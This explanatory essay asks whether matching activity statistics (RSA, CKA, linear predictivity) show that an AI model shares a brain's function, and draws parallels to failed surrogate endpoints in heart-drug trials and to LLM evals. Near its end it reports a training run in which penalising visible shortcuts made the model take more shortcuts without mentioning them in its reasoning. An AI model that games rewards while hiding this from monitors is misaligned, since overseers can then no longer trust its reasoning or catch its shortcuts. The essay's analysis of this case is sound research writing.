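# When similar internal activity shows that an AI model shares a brain's or another system's function

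## The inference from similar activity to shared function

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up numbers from the layer before it, weighting some more than others, and passes on a new number. Training adjusts the weights until the network does a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph. A unit's activity is the number it passes on for a given input. Activity can also be measured in brains. An electrode can record how often a nerve cell fires while a monkey looks at a picture, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels, as an indirect sign of cell activity.

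Recording a system's internal activity produces a table of numbers, with one row per input and one column per unit, cell or voxel. A model and a brain can receive the same pictures or sentences, so researchers can compare their tables. An activity statistic is a number or table that summarises how a system's internal units respond to a set of inputs, and researchers in neuroscience and AI use several of them to score how alike two systems are. The system the model is compared with, whether a brain, a small nerve circuit or another network, is the target system. When the score is high, researchers often make the stronger claim that the model does what the target does, perhaps even in the same way. How well the score supports that claim depends on what the score leaves out and on what "does the same" means.

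### What the scores measure and what they leave out

Comparing the two systems unit by unit rarely works, although it would be the simplest method. If two networks start training from different random weights, the same unit will not do the same job in both, and recordings from a brain region and a network layer seldom contain the same number of units. The common statistics avoid these problems by discarding some of the detail.

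Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares pairs of inputs. For each system, the researcher takes the activity pattern for every input (one row of the table) and works out how far it lies from the pattern for every other input. The distances fill a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), whose entry for inputs i and j is

D(i, j) = d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two patterns and d is a measure of distance. One choice for d is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Another is correlation distance, 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between the two patterns. With n inputs the table has n(n − 1)/2 distinct entries, and the RSA score is the correlation between those entries in one system's RDM and the same entries in the other's. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*,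 prefer a rank correlation, which asks only whether both systems put the distances in the same order.

The idea predates its use on brains, and Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, traces it to an experiment by Laakso and Cottrell in 2000. They trained small networks to classify colours, varying how each network received its inputs and how many internal units it had. The units could not be compared directly, but the distances between the activity patterns that different inputs produced correlated highly across networks.

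RSA can find a perfect match between two systems that track different features. Suppose system A has a single unit, which responds to pictures of a cat, a dog and a truck with 0, 1 and 5. System B also has one unit, which responds with 10, 12 and 20. The distances between responses are 1 (cat to dog), 4 (dog to truck) and 5 (cat to truck) in A, and 2, 8 and 10 in B. Each distance in B is double the one in A, so the two RDMs correlate perfectly. Yet A may track animal shape while B tracks background brightness, if the truck was photographed in bright sun and the animals indoors. Background brightness is then a confound, a feature that varies together with the feature of interest and can produce the match by itself.

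Suppose we add a fourth picture, of the same cat against a background as bright as the truck's. A responds with 0, as before, and B responds with 20. The correlation over the six distances among the four pictures is about −0.19, down from 1 with three pictures. Neither system has changed, but the first three pictures didn't reveal the difference between them.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also works from similarities among inputs, but in one step. Call the two activity tables X and Y, with the same inputs in the same rows, and subtract from each column its mean. The linear version, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define it, is

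CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The top line adds up how strongly every unit in one system varies with every unit in the other, and the bottom line scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, gives the geometric reading: each system has a table of similarities between inputs, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. For the cat, dog and truck, the centred responses are −2, −1 and 3 in A and −4, −2 and 6 in B, and CKA is 1.

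Linear predictivity takes a more direct route and tries to rebuild the target from the model. For each cell or voxel in the target, the researcher fits a weighted sum of the model's units,

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ (plus a constant)

on some of the inputs, then checks the prediction ŷ against the real response y on inputs held out of the fitting. A common score is the share of variation explained, R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where ȳ is the mean response. Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision models against brain recordings, relies on scores of this family. As Kieval notes, the weighted sum has a rationale within neuroscience itself: no two brains have matching cells, so researchers already treat a region as equivalent across individuals if a weighted sum of one person's cells reproduces the other's. In the example, B's response to the first three pictures is always 10 plus twice A's,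 and the fit is perfect. For the cat in bright light the same rule predicts 10, and B gives 20. Held-out inputs expose a fit that has merely memorised its data, but they expose a confound only if some of them break it, and inputs from the same collection often don't.

Picturing each input as a point in a space with one axis per unit helps show what each score does not measure. Rotating all the points together changes each unit's responses but preserves the distances between inputs.

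| Score | Which unit does what | Rotation | Overall scale | Separate rescaling of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distance | ignored | ignored | ignored | counts |
| RSA with correlation distance | ignored | counts | ignored | counts |
| Linear CKA | ignored | ignored | ignored | counts |
| Linear predictivity (plain fit, model's side) | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |

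A similarity score that ignores all reversible linear mixing of a layer's units ignores too much, even though a later layer could undo that mixing. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such a score generally gives the same value whatever the layer contains, because some weighted sum of that many units can reproduce any set of responses to those inputs. Linear predictivity avoids this problem only because it is tested on held-out inputs. It is also one-sided, since a model that contains a good copy of the target's activity can score perfectly even if it contains a great deal else.

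CKA can also miss a real match. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical paper on alignment between networks that solve hard tasks, points out that raw CKA is sensitive to duplicated units and to unequal scaling of features. Suppose a system has two units whose responses are uncorrelated and equally variable, and a copy of it includes the first unit ten times. The copy carries the same information, but CKA between the two systems is 0.77, whereas identical systems score 1. The paper also shows formally that a high CKA value from a finite set of inputs establishes a match only on those inputs, unless they are rich enough to determine the responses across the whole task.

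Recordings from brains are noisy, so even a perfect model would fall short of a perfect score. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that noise. For RSA, Nili and colleagues estimate it from the differences between people. The upper bound is the average correlation between each person's RDM and the mean RDM of the whole group. That is slightly too generous, because each person's noise has gone into the mean. The lower bound compares each person with the mean of everyone else:

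upper = average over people of r(D of this person, mean D of all)

lower = average over people of r(D of this person, mean D of the others)

If the best model tested scores below the ceiling, a better model should exist. If it reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1, the experiment needs better data.

Reaching the ceiling doesn't prove that a model is right. Nili and colleagues simulated brain data for 12 people looking at 92 images by adding noise to a pattern they had chosen, so they knew the true model. The true model scored highest when they used one kind of rank correlation (Kendall's τ_A). When they used the more familiar Spearman correlation, two cruder models that only sorted the images into categories scored higher than the true model by a statistically significant margin, and all three fell within the ceiling range.

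### What "function" can mean

Two systems may share a function in the sense that they behave alike on the tested inputs. In a stronger sense, they also behave alike on new inputs, such as photographs taken in fog when all the test pictures were clear. In the most demanding sense, they share a mechanism, meaning the internal steps that produce the behaviour.

Two systems can agree in one sense without agreeing in the others. A model can match people on ordinary inputs and fail on new ones. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, describes a model that correctly labels a photograph of the author's chihuahua but labels the dog a microwave after faint, carefully chosen noise is added. A person sees no difference between the two pictures. Two systems can also behave identically but work by different mechanisms.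 Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, ask the reader to imagine two mantelpiece clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both show the time, but you could not learn how one works by opening the other.

An alignment-relevant function is one that bears on whether a model does what people intend, such as honesty or reliance on the intended features when conditions change. For these functions, matching behaviour on the tested inputs is usually too weak a standard for shared function. A model that answers truthfully and a model that tells people what they already believe will give the same answers wherever people's beliefs are correct. The concern is with cases where those beliefs are wrong, and the mechanism matters because it determines what the model will do in them.

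Alignment researchers have several reasons to hope that similar activity is evidence of shared function. One is the problem of finding human concepts inside a model, which they call ontology identification. To direct a system towards something people care about, it would help to know where the system's activity represents that thing, and the search would be much easier if models and brains divided up the world in similar ways. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the stronger claim that the world itself breaks down into certain compact summaries, and that most systems that learn about the world will arrive at them. Agreement between brains and networks would support this hypothesis but not establish it, because the agreement could come from a shared quirk of design rather than the structure of the world.

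The Transmitter essay has a more practical aim, which is to give AI systems some of the abilities of human brains. People can still recognise a chihuahua in an image when added noise makes an AI model label it a microwave. They also usually understand the purpose of an instruction, so they do "what we mean, not what we say". If researchers understood how brains do this, they might be able to reproduce it in AI systems and use methods from neuroscience to help check the result. A similarity score would then be useful mainly as a sign that the AI system had acquired the ability.

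### The missing premise

Set out in full, the inference runs like this:

1. On a chosen set of inputs, the model matches the target system on an activity statistic.
2. Systems that match on that statistic share the function in question.
3. So the model shares the function with the target system.

An experiment can establish the first premise, that the internal activity is similar. The second premise, that similar activity indicates shared function, often goes unstated. An alignment argument also requires the target system to have the desirable function. We can't take that for granted with human brains, and The Transmitter essay warns against assuming that everything about humans is safe.

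Guest and Martin attack the second premise, arguing that "correlation does not imply cognition". They collect claims from research that compares networks with brains and restate them in formal logic. Let P be "the model correlates with human behavioural or brain data" and Q be "the model does what humans do". Many papers, they argue, read as though the researchers reasoned "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". This argument is valid, but the researchers would not defend "if P then Q" when asked, because they accept that very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs (philosophers call this multiple realizability). They instead believe "if Q then P", that a model which does what humans do will correlate with human data. Inferring Q from that belief and P is a fallacy known as affirming the consequent.

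They also argue that anyone who really held "if P then Q" would have to accept that a model which does not do what humans do cannot correlate with human data. Networks plainly fail to do what humans do on images altered to fool them, but researchers respond that the network needs different training or a better design, and they still accept the correlation. Researchers therefore apply the rule only when it favours the model.

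This seems right as a point about proof. But scientists rarely offer a match as proof, and almost all evidence for a theory takes the form Guest and Martin object to, in which a theory's prediction comes true and confidence in the theory rises. They acknowledge this, saying that they do not recommend deductive rules for inductive problems and that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. They ask instead that facts about the subject justify the inference, an idea they take from the philosopher John Norton. For example, you can infer the melting point of all samples of a chemical element from one sample, because elements are uniform. An inference of the same logical form fails for wax, because waxes differ in composition.

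For activity statistics, the fact that would supply the licence is how often systems without the function match anyway. Call this the false-match rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much depends on it:

P(shared | match) = P(match | shared) × P(shared) / P(match)

where P(match) counts all the matches, true and false. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 200 share the function (a prior probability of 0.2), and suppose that a model which shares it has a 0.9 chance of matching. That gives 180 true matches. If the false-match rate is 0.6, then 480 of the other 800 models match as well, and the probability that a matching model shares the function is 180/660, or 0.27. The match has barely moved the estimate. If the false-match rate is 0.05, only 40 of the 800 match, and the probability is 180/220, or 0.82. The similarity score could be identical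 in the two situations. With these figures a match makes shared function more likely than not only when the false-match rate is below 0.225.

A failure to match can be more informative than a match. With the false-match rate at 0.6, 20 models that share the function fail to match, along with 320 that do not share it, so a failure lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.06. These numbers give some support to Guest and Martin's complaint about one-sided reasoning, because a researcher who counts matches and explains away mismatches is discarding the more informative evidence. The calculation assumes that sharing the function nearly always produces a match, but the duplicated units that pull CKA down to 0.77 show that it may not.

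The false-match rate for RSA or CKA depends on the threshold for a match, the inputs tested, and the sense of function meant. In the simulation by Nili and colleagues, all but one of the candidate models were significantly related to the simulated brain data, although only one was the true model. They call explaining some of the variation "a very low bar". The inputs matter because three pictures that confound shape with brightness will produce false matches that a fourth picture would expose. The sense of function matters because a statistic might rarely give a false match for behaviour on the tested inputs but often give one for mechanism.

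Guest and Martin rightly warn that moving to probabilities does not by itself justify the inference, because a researcher who makes up a convenient false-match rate is still assuming the missing premise. Estimating that rate properly requires systems whose function is known in some other way. Medical researchers face the same requirement when they use a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

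### Whether RSA can reveal a mechanism

Philosophers of science disagree about RSA, and Kieval defends it with conditions. Kieval argues that RSA tests whether a model and a brain region show the same causal pattern, meaning a regularity that one can identify reliably, follow over time and use to predict better than chance. Kieval gives the example of a computer playing chess against itself. With enough calculation, one could predict the game as a grid of flashing pixels, but describing it as knights and rooks makes prediction far easier, though it loses some detail. Clusters in an RDM, such as animals in one group and objects in another, are meant to be like the knights and rooks. If the model and the brain share these clusters, an experimenter can alter the model and draw conclusions about the brain, which is much harder to alter. Kieval expects this to work because a demanding task limits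 the mechanisms that can perform it, so systems that solve similar tasks will tend to develop the same patterns.

One of Kieval's examples shows how careful design can support the inference. In a 2018 brain-imaging study, Martin and colleagues (a different Martin) wanted to separate what objects look like from what they are for. A hairdryer, for example, looks like a gun but belongs with a hairbrush. They used volunteers' answers to questions about the objects to build one RDM for appearance and another for concept, and checked that the two were not significantly correlated. This meant that a brain region could not match the concept RDM merely because similar concepts look similar. Activity in one region, the perirhinal cortex, matched both RDMs. The researchers had lowered the false-match rate before they took the measurement.

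Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, replies that RSA does not settle the mechanism because the result depends on the choice of distance. Correlation distance ignores how strongly a population of cells responds overall, while Euclidean distance counts it. Each choice is a different guess about what information the next stage of the brain uses, and researchers seldom test which guess is right. The paper's main example is a 2014 study in which Ramírez and colleagues showed people faces turned to five angles and examined the responses of a face-sensitive brain area. With correlation distance, the data favoured the hypothesis that each cell prefers a single view. With Euclidean distance, that hypothesis did no better than a rival hypothesis that cells respond alike to mirror-image views. The two hypotheses come from competing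 theories of how people recognise faces, so the choice of distance affects whether the data favour one theory over the other.

Kieval acknowledges that such choices matter. In one well-known set of brain recordings, the grouping of faces and bodies in the RDM nearly disappears when the analyst includes 10,000 voxels instead of a smaller, more responsive set. Kieval argues that scientists may choose the analysis that brings out the pattern they are looking for if they have good theoretical and empirical reasons. That is reasonable, but the inference to shared function then depends heavily on those reasons and not just on the similarity score. Grujičić complains that studies comparing networks with brains seldom give such reasons.

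Grujičić's second objection concerns content, or what the activity is about. Two systems can have similar RDMs even if one tracks the shapes of objects and the other tracks their textures, provided that objects with similar shapes also have similar textures. Kieval had already partly conceded this, allowing that RSA may link a model to a mechanism even when the evidence doesn't settle content. That may be acceptable to a neuroscientist, but it leaves out most of what alignment researchers want to know, because they need to know the content to tell whether a model is tracking the truth or only something that usually accompanies it.

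Both accounts allow that experiments could justify using RSA, and Grujičić proposes a way to test which distance measure to trust. Researchers would show many networks with different designs unusual pictures, such as silhouettes and drawings, and record the kinds of errors each network makes. A measure that picks up something relevant to recognising objects should rate two networks as similar when they make similar errors. If it rates two networks as very similar but they fail on different pictures, it is probably measuring something else. Grujičić regards this as a good start and suggests a stricter test: directly changing the pattern of activity in a population of cells to see whether recognition changes with it.

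## Heart-rhythm drugs and the failure of surrogate endpoints

Doctors who test a new drug usually want to know whether patients live longer or avoid heart attacks and strokes. Measuring those outcomes may take thousands of patients and several years. A surrogate endpoint is a substitute measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that changes sooner and in more patients, so trials that use one are faster and cheaper. Medical researchers have often been able to check whether a surrogate leads to the right conclusion by running the longer trial and counting the deaths. The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint involves drugs for irregular heartbeats.

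### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

By the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had many ventricular premature beats, which are extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, out of step with its normal rhythm. The link was plausible because a heart attack damages part of the heart muscle, and electrical signals travel unevenly through damaged tissue. An extra beat at the wrong moment can set a signal circling through that tissue, so that the chambers quiver instead of pumping. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that irregular beats and weak pumping each predicted death independently of the other, which suggests that the extra beats were not only a sign of a badly weakened heart.

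Encainide and flecainide suppress extra heartbeats by blocking some of the sodium channels in heart-muscle cells. These channels are pores that let sodium rush in when a cell fires, so blocking them makes cells less likely to fire out of turn. In NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls that doctors expected the drugs to prevent sudden death because they removed extra beats, which were linked to a higher risk of it. Doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions on this basis. When a few sceptics proposed comparing the drugs with a placebo, many colleagues thought the drugs so obviously worked that withholding them would be unethical.

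The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was the trial the sceptics wanted. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, an entry in a clinical trials database, 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400. Eligible patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Before randomisation, each patient tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine, and could continue only if a drug suppressed their extra beats. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this first stage and 1,727 (75%) had passed it. Those who passed were then randomly assigned to stay on the drug or receive a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

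This design made CAST an unusually direct test of the surrogate. The investigators already knew that the drugs suppressed extra beats in the patients they randomised, so a failure to suppress them could not explain a bad result.

In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them had died. The CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) counted 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo. The final report by Echt and colleagues covers slightly more patients, with an average follow-up of ten months:

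| Cause of death (final 1991 figures) | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

By these figures, 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated, and most of the extra deaths were of the kind the drugs were supposed to prevent.

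Doctors had little warning of this. Echt and colleagues found no difference between the groups in non-fatal problems such as fainting or heart failure. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a review of the interim results, reports that more than 3,000 patients had taken the two drugs in earlier studies without any indication of the danger. Without a placebo group for comparison, doctors could easily have attributed a sudden death in a heart patient to the disease. The investigators continued with moricizine alone but stopped that trial early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: first CAST ... then CAST-II* reports excess heart deaths in the first two weeks on the drug and little prospect of a long-term benefit.

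Echt and colleagues could not explain the deaths. Later evidence suggests that the drugs became dangerous during ischaemia, a shortage of blood reaching the heart muscle. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a review of flecainide, reports that the drug provoked dangerous rhythms in dogs with ongoing ischaemia at about a twentieth of the concentration it took in dogs with older damage. In CAST, the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients with a type of heart attack that tends to leave living muscle short of blood, compared with 1.7 in patients with the other main type, according to *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy*.

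If this explanation is right, the recordings of extra beats were accurate but were made under the wrong conditions. The drugs made the heart's rhythm look better on an ordinary day but made it less stable when the heart's blood supply was next interrupted. A similarity score has the same weakness when researchers calculate it only on ordinary inputs.

### How a surrogate can mislead

In a 1996 review, the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four ways a surrogate can fail. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces them as causal diagrams. In the simplest case, the surrogate does not help cause the outcome. If extra beats had been only a by-product of a scarred heart, for example, removing them would not have changed the death rate.

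A marker can also lie on just one of several routes by which a disease causes harm. A drug that blocks only that route will improve the marker a great deal but help the patient less than the marker suggests. A drug can also have effects unrelated to the disease process, which is probably what happened in CAST. This explanation also fits the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which lowered blood sugar but, according to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, did not reduce heart disease and put more patients in hospital with heart failure.

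In the remaining case, the drug works but the marker doesn't show it, either because the drug acts by another route or because the marker is too insensitive. People with chronic granulomatous disease, a rare inherited disorder, get repeated serious infections because their white blood cells can't make enough superoxide, a chemical that helps kill bacteria. Researchers expected interferon gamma to help by increasing superoxide production, which a short trial could have measured. They instead ran a longer trial and counted infections. Patients on interferon had far fewer serious infections than patients on placebo, although their superoxide production hardly changed. A short trial measuring superoxide would probably have led the researchers to abandon a useful drug.

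Similarity scores can also produce this opposite error. For example, duplicated units can lower CKA, and a researcher who took the lower score as evidence of a different function would be wrong in the same way as the conclusion of the short interferon trial would have been.

### Prentice's criteria and the surrogate paradox

A marker that correlates with the outcome may still fail in any of these ways, so correlation is too weak a requirement. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter one. For Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, a measurement is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. In a simplified form that leaves out the timing of events, the two main criteria are

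P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)

The top line requires that once you know a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient had tells you nothing more about the outcome. The bottom line requires the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome. To see why the top line matters, write the chance of the outcome under a given treatment as a sum over the possible surrogate values:

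P(Y | Z) = Σ P(Y | S = s) × P(S = s | Z)

The treatment now appears only in the last factor, so it can't change the outcome without also changing the distribution of the surrogate.

Berger (2004) points out in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* that even when a surrogate meets the criterion, researchers cannot infer an effect on the outcome from an effect on the surrogate. A treatment might move some patients to riskier surrogate values and others to safer ones, leaving the overall risk unchanged. Prentice excludes this case with an additional assumption, which he thinks is usually harmless but which researchers have to justify.

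In CAST, the extra beats failed the main criterion for a surrogate endpoint. If the drugs had affected survival only through the extra beats, and patients with fewer extra beats were less likely to die, then suppressing the beats would have reduced deaths. Deaths rose, so the drugs must have affected survival in some other way.

Prentice also insists that a measurement is a surrogate only for particular treatments. How much people smoke could stand in for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking education, but not in a trial of a pill meant to prevent cancer in smokers. The same limit should apply to similarity scores. A score that tracks function when researchers change a network's training images may not do so when they change its training objective.

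In what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a marker that predicts an outcome but makes the outcome itself worse. The paradox can arise very easily. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 heart patients, 500 have frequent extra beats. Without treatment, 10% of those 500 die, and 2% of the others. A drug then reduces the number with frequent beats to 100.

| | Deaths among patients with frequent extra beats | Deaths among the others | Total deaths |
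|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 50 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 60 |
| Drug that acts only through the beats | 10 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 28 |
| Drug that also adds 6 percentage points of risk for everyone | 16 of 100 | 72 of 900 | 88 |

In the bottom row, patients with frequent beats are still twice as likely to die as the others. A doctor who looked only at treated patients would correctly conclude that the marker identifies those at greatest risk, but would have to compare them with untreated patients to see that the drug is killing people.

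Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, trace work on the paradox back to 2007. That work includes Tyler VanderWeele's 2013 proof that a positive association between surrogate and outcome does not guarantee that a treatment affects both in the same direction. They emphasise that even a randomised trial cannot show whether the drug helped the same people whose marker it improved, because each patient either takes the drug or does not. They therefore score a surrogate by the worst case that fits the data, and the score shrinks towards zero if the data allow the marker and the outcome to move in opposite directions.

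### Surrogates that work

HIV viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood, is a standard surrogate for the development of AIDS. It works because the virus destroys immune cells as it multiplies, and antiretroviral drugs help by stopping it from multiplying. The marker therefore tracks both the main way the infection causes illness and the way the drugs prevent it. It can't reveal toxic side effects, so researchers have to look for those separately.

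A measurement can be closely connected with a disease and still fail as a surrogate endpoint. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a kind of immune cell, so the number of them in the blood, called the CD4 count, is central to the disease. But in a 1993 analysis listed by the National Academies, Lin and colleagues found that the CD4 count didn't meet Prentice's criteria, because it accounted for only part of the effect of zidovudine, an early HIV drug, on the time until patients' first critical event.

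*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline, cites an analysis of 123 trials of blood-pressure drugs with 613,815 participants. The more a treatment lowered blood pressure, the more it reduced strokes, heart failure and deaths. This evidence is much stronger than the observation that people with high blood pressure have more strokes, because the trials show what happens when doctors change blood pressure.

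In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026), Dean, Neufeld and colleagues apply similar reasoning to surrogates that AI models generate. They consider a model that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Suppose researchers train the model on untreated patients, then compare its predictions before and after a treatment. Even if the model is highly accurate in untreated patients, the comparison is valid only if the treatment's effect shows up in the recording through a feature the model learned to use. Without outcomes from treated patients, researchers can't test this assumption and must rely on what they know about how the treatment works.

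*Heartbroken study raises concerns over certainty of efficacy*, in Pharmaceutical Manufacturer, describes a Yale study of 220 cardiovascular trials that used surrogate endpoints and were published in three leading medical journals between 1990 and 2011. The treatment improved the surrogate in 157 of them. Only 59 of the 220 led to a later trial that measured outcomes for patients. Of those later trials, 24 confirmed a positive surrogate result and 20 contradicted one.

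Treatments benefited patients in 24 (55%) of the 44 cases where a surrogate improved and someone checked for a benefit. Calculating a false-match rate from these cases would also require knowing how many ineffective treatments had failed to improve the surrogate. The 55% may not apply to untested treatments, since companies choose which drugs to take into larger trials. But all of these surrogates had seemed good enough to use in a trial that a leading journal published. Even when a benefit is real, surrogate trials tend to overestimate it, by more than 40% on average according to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*.

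### Surrogacy across trials

The blood-pressure analysis is an example of evidence for trial-level surrogacy, the property that, across many interventions, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome. Each trial contributes a single point with two coordinates, the treatment's effect on the surrogate (τ_S) and its effect on the outcome (τ_Y). The strength of the relationship is the squared correlation across trials:

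R² = Cov(τ_S, τ_Y)² / (Var(τ_S) × Var(τ_Y))

A correlation across patients uses one data point per person and shows whether people with a worse marker have worse outcomes. People with more extra heartbeats did have worse outcomes, but the marker would have failed a trial-level test, because drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats did not save lives.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this idea to products built on language models, such as customer-support agents. Before releasing a change, a company usually runs an evaluation, or "eval," in which the changed system answers a fixed set of test questions and a person or another AI model grades the answers. But the company cares about how real users respond, which it can measure by giving the change to a random half of them (an A/B test). Many companies would like to skip this slower test when the eval result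 is good enough. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, argues that they can safely skip it only if past changes that raised eval scores also tended to improve outcomes for users. Agreement between the eval's grades and human grades doesn't establish this.

He proves that trial-level surrogacy and Prentice's main criterion are logically independent, so that a surrogate can have either property without the other. Suppose that within every intervention

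S = δZ + noise and Y = (c/δ)S + noise

where δ is 1 or 2, c is +1 or −1, and chance sets both separately for each intervention. The treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, as Prentice requires. Its effect on the surrogate is δ and its effect on the outcome is c. Knowing δ tells you nothing about c, so whatever the improvement in the surrogate, the chance that the intervention harms users is one half. The surrogate fails because the link between surrogate and outcome reverses from one intervention to another.

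Suppose instead that S = δZ + noise and Y = δZ + separate noise. The treatment's effects on S and Y are always equal, so the effect on the surrogate perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome across interventions. But S is a noisy reading for any one user, so knowing whether that user received the treatment still helps predict Y. The surrogate therefore fails Prentice's criterion, even though it is what a company needs.

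So even if a researcher showed convincingly that the activity behind a similarity score also produces the behaviour in one network, that would not establish that raising the score in other networks improves their behaviour.

#### Noise, bias and mixed groups

Random error can hide a good surrogate. Schultzberg's worked example is a support agent for which the true R² between eval effects and user effects is 0.6. The eval effects have a true variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, so only 4/5 of the variation that the company observes is real. For the user effects, true variance and noise variance are both 0.09, so the real share is 1/2. The squared correlation that the company observes is therefore

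0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A company that took this figure at face value would think the eval much worse than it is. If it knows how noisy its measurements are, it can subtract the noise variances and get a figure close to the true one. Brain recordings and many tests of behaviour are also noisy, so a weak relationship between similarity scores and test results does not by itself show that the scores are a poor guide.

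In another example, a change improves the true quality of the agent's answers by 2 percentage points, but the AI model that grades them is 3 percentage points less likely to mark a good answer as good when it is written in the new style. With Schultzberg's other figures, the measured effect is a loss of 0.25 points. Testing more questions does not correct this bias, and it makes the company more certain that the change made the answers worse.

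Combining different kinds of intervention can create a correlation that does not exist within any one kind. Schultzberg imagines two groups of changes, perhaps small edits to instructions and replacements of the whole model. Within each group, eval effects and user effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. One group averages −3 on both measures and the other averages +3. Pooling the groups gives an R² of 0.81, which reflects only the gap between them. Researchers who compare similarity scores across very different networks run the same risk. If modern networks have higher scores and do the task better than old ones, the correlation will be high even if the score doesn't predict which of two modern networks does the task better.

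Extending a negative finding too far is also a mistake. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors wrongly applied the CAST results to patients with many other heart conditions, though the trial had enrolled only high-risk survivors of heart attacks. Evidence that a surrogate fails, like evidence that it works, applies only to the kinds of patients and treatments studied.

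#### From a good surrogate to a decision

Even a strong trial-level relationship is not enough to make many decisions. In the support-agent example, the company wants at most a 10% chance of releasing a change that fails to help users. With a true R² of 0.6, it can release changes that raise the eval score by at least 2.94 percentage points and reject those that lower it by 3.02 or more. These rules settle about 20% of the changes, and the other 80% still need an A/B test.

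Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website known for testing several headlines for each article on its readers. After exclusions, the data contained 183 interventions, each a change from one headline to another. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. To satisfy the 10% rule, a headline's rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change needed a test with readers. The result shows that a precisely measured surrogate can still fail if it measures the wrong thing, but it is weak evidence against evals in general, because Schultzberg deliberately chose an eval that measured something other than the outcome.

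A company that adopts a surrogate and releases high-scoring changes without an A/B test also stops learning how those changes affect users. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, large eval gains stop helping users partway through, as might happen if engineers learned to improve the score without improving the product. The share of released changes that fail to help rises to 31%, although the rule was meant to keep it to at most 10%. If the company monitors only the A/B tests it still runs on changes with middling scores, it detects the problem in just 1.7% of simulated runs. If it instead audits a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise release untested, it detects the problem in 96% of runs.

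### From heart drugs to similarity scores

Something similar happened while an AI model was being trained. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, such as ways of getting a good grade without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement, and the penalty also made the reasoning less useful for finding the remaining shortcuts.

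The parts of the three cases line up as follows:

| | Heart drugs | Google's training run | Comparing a model with a target system |
|---|---|---|---|
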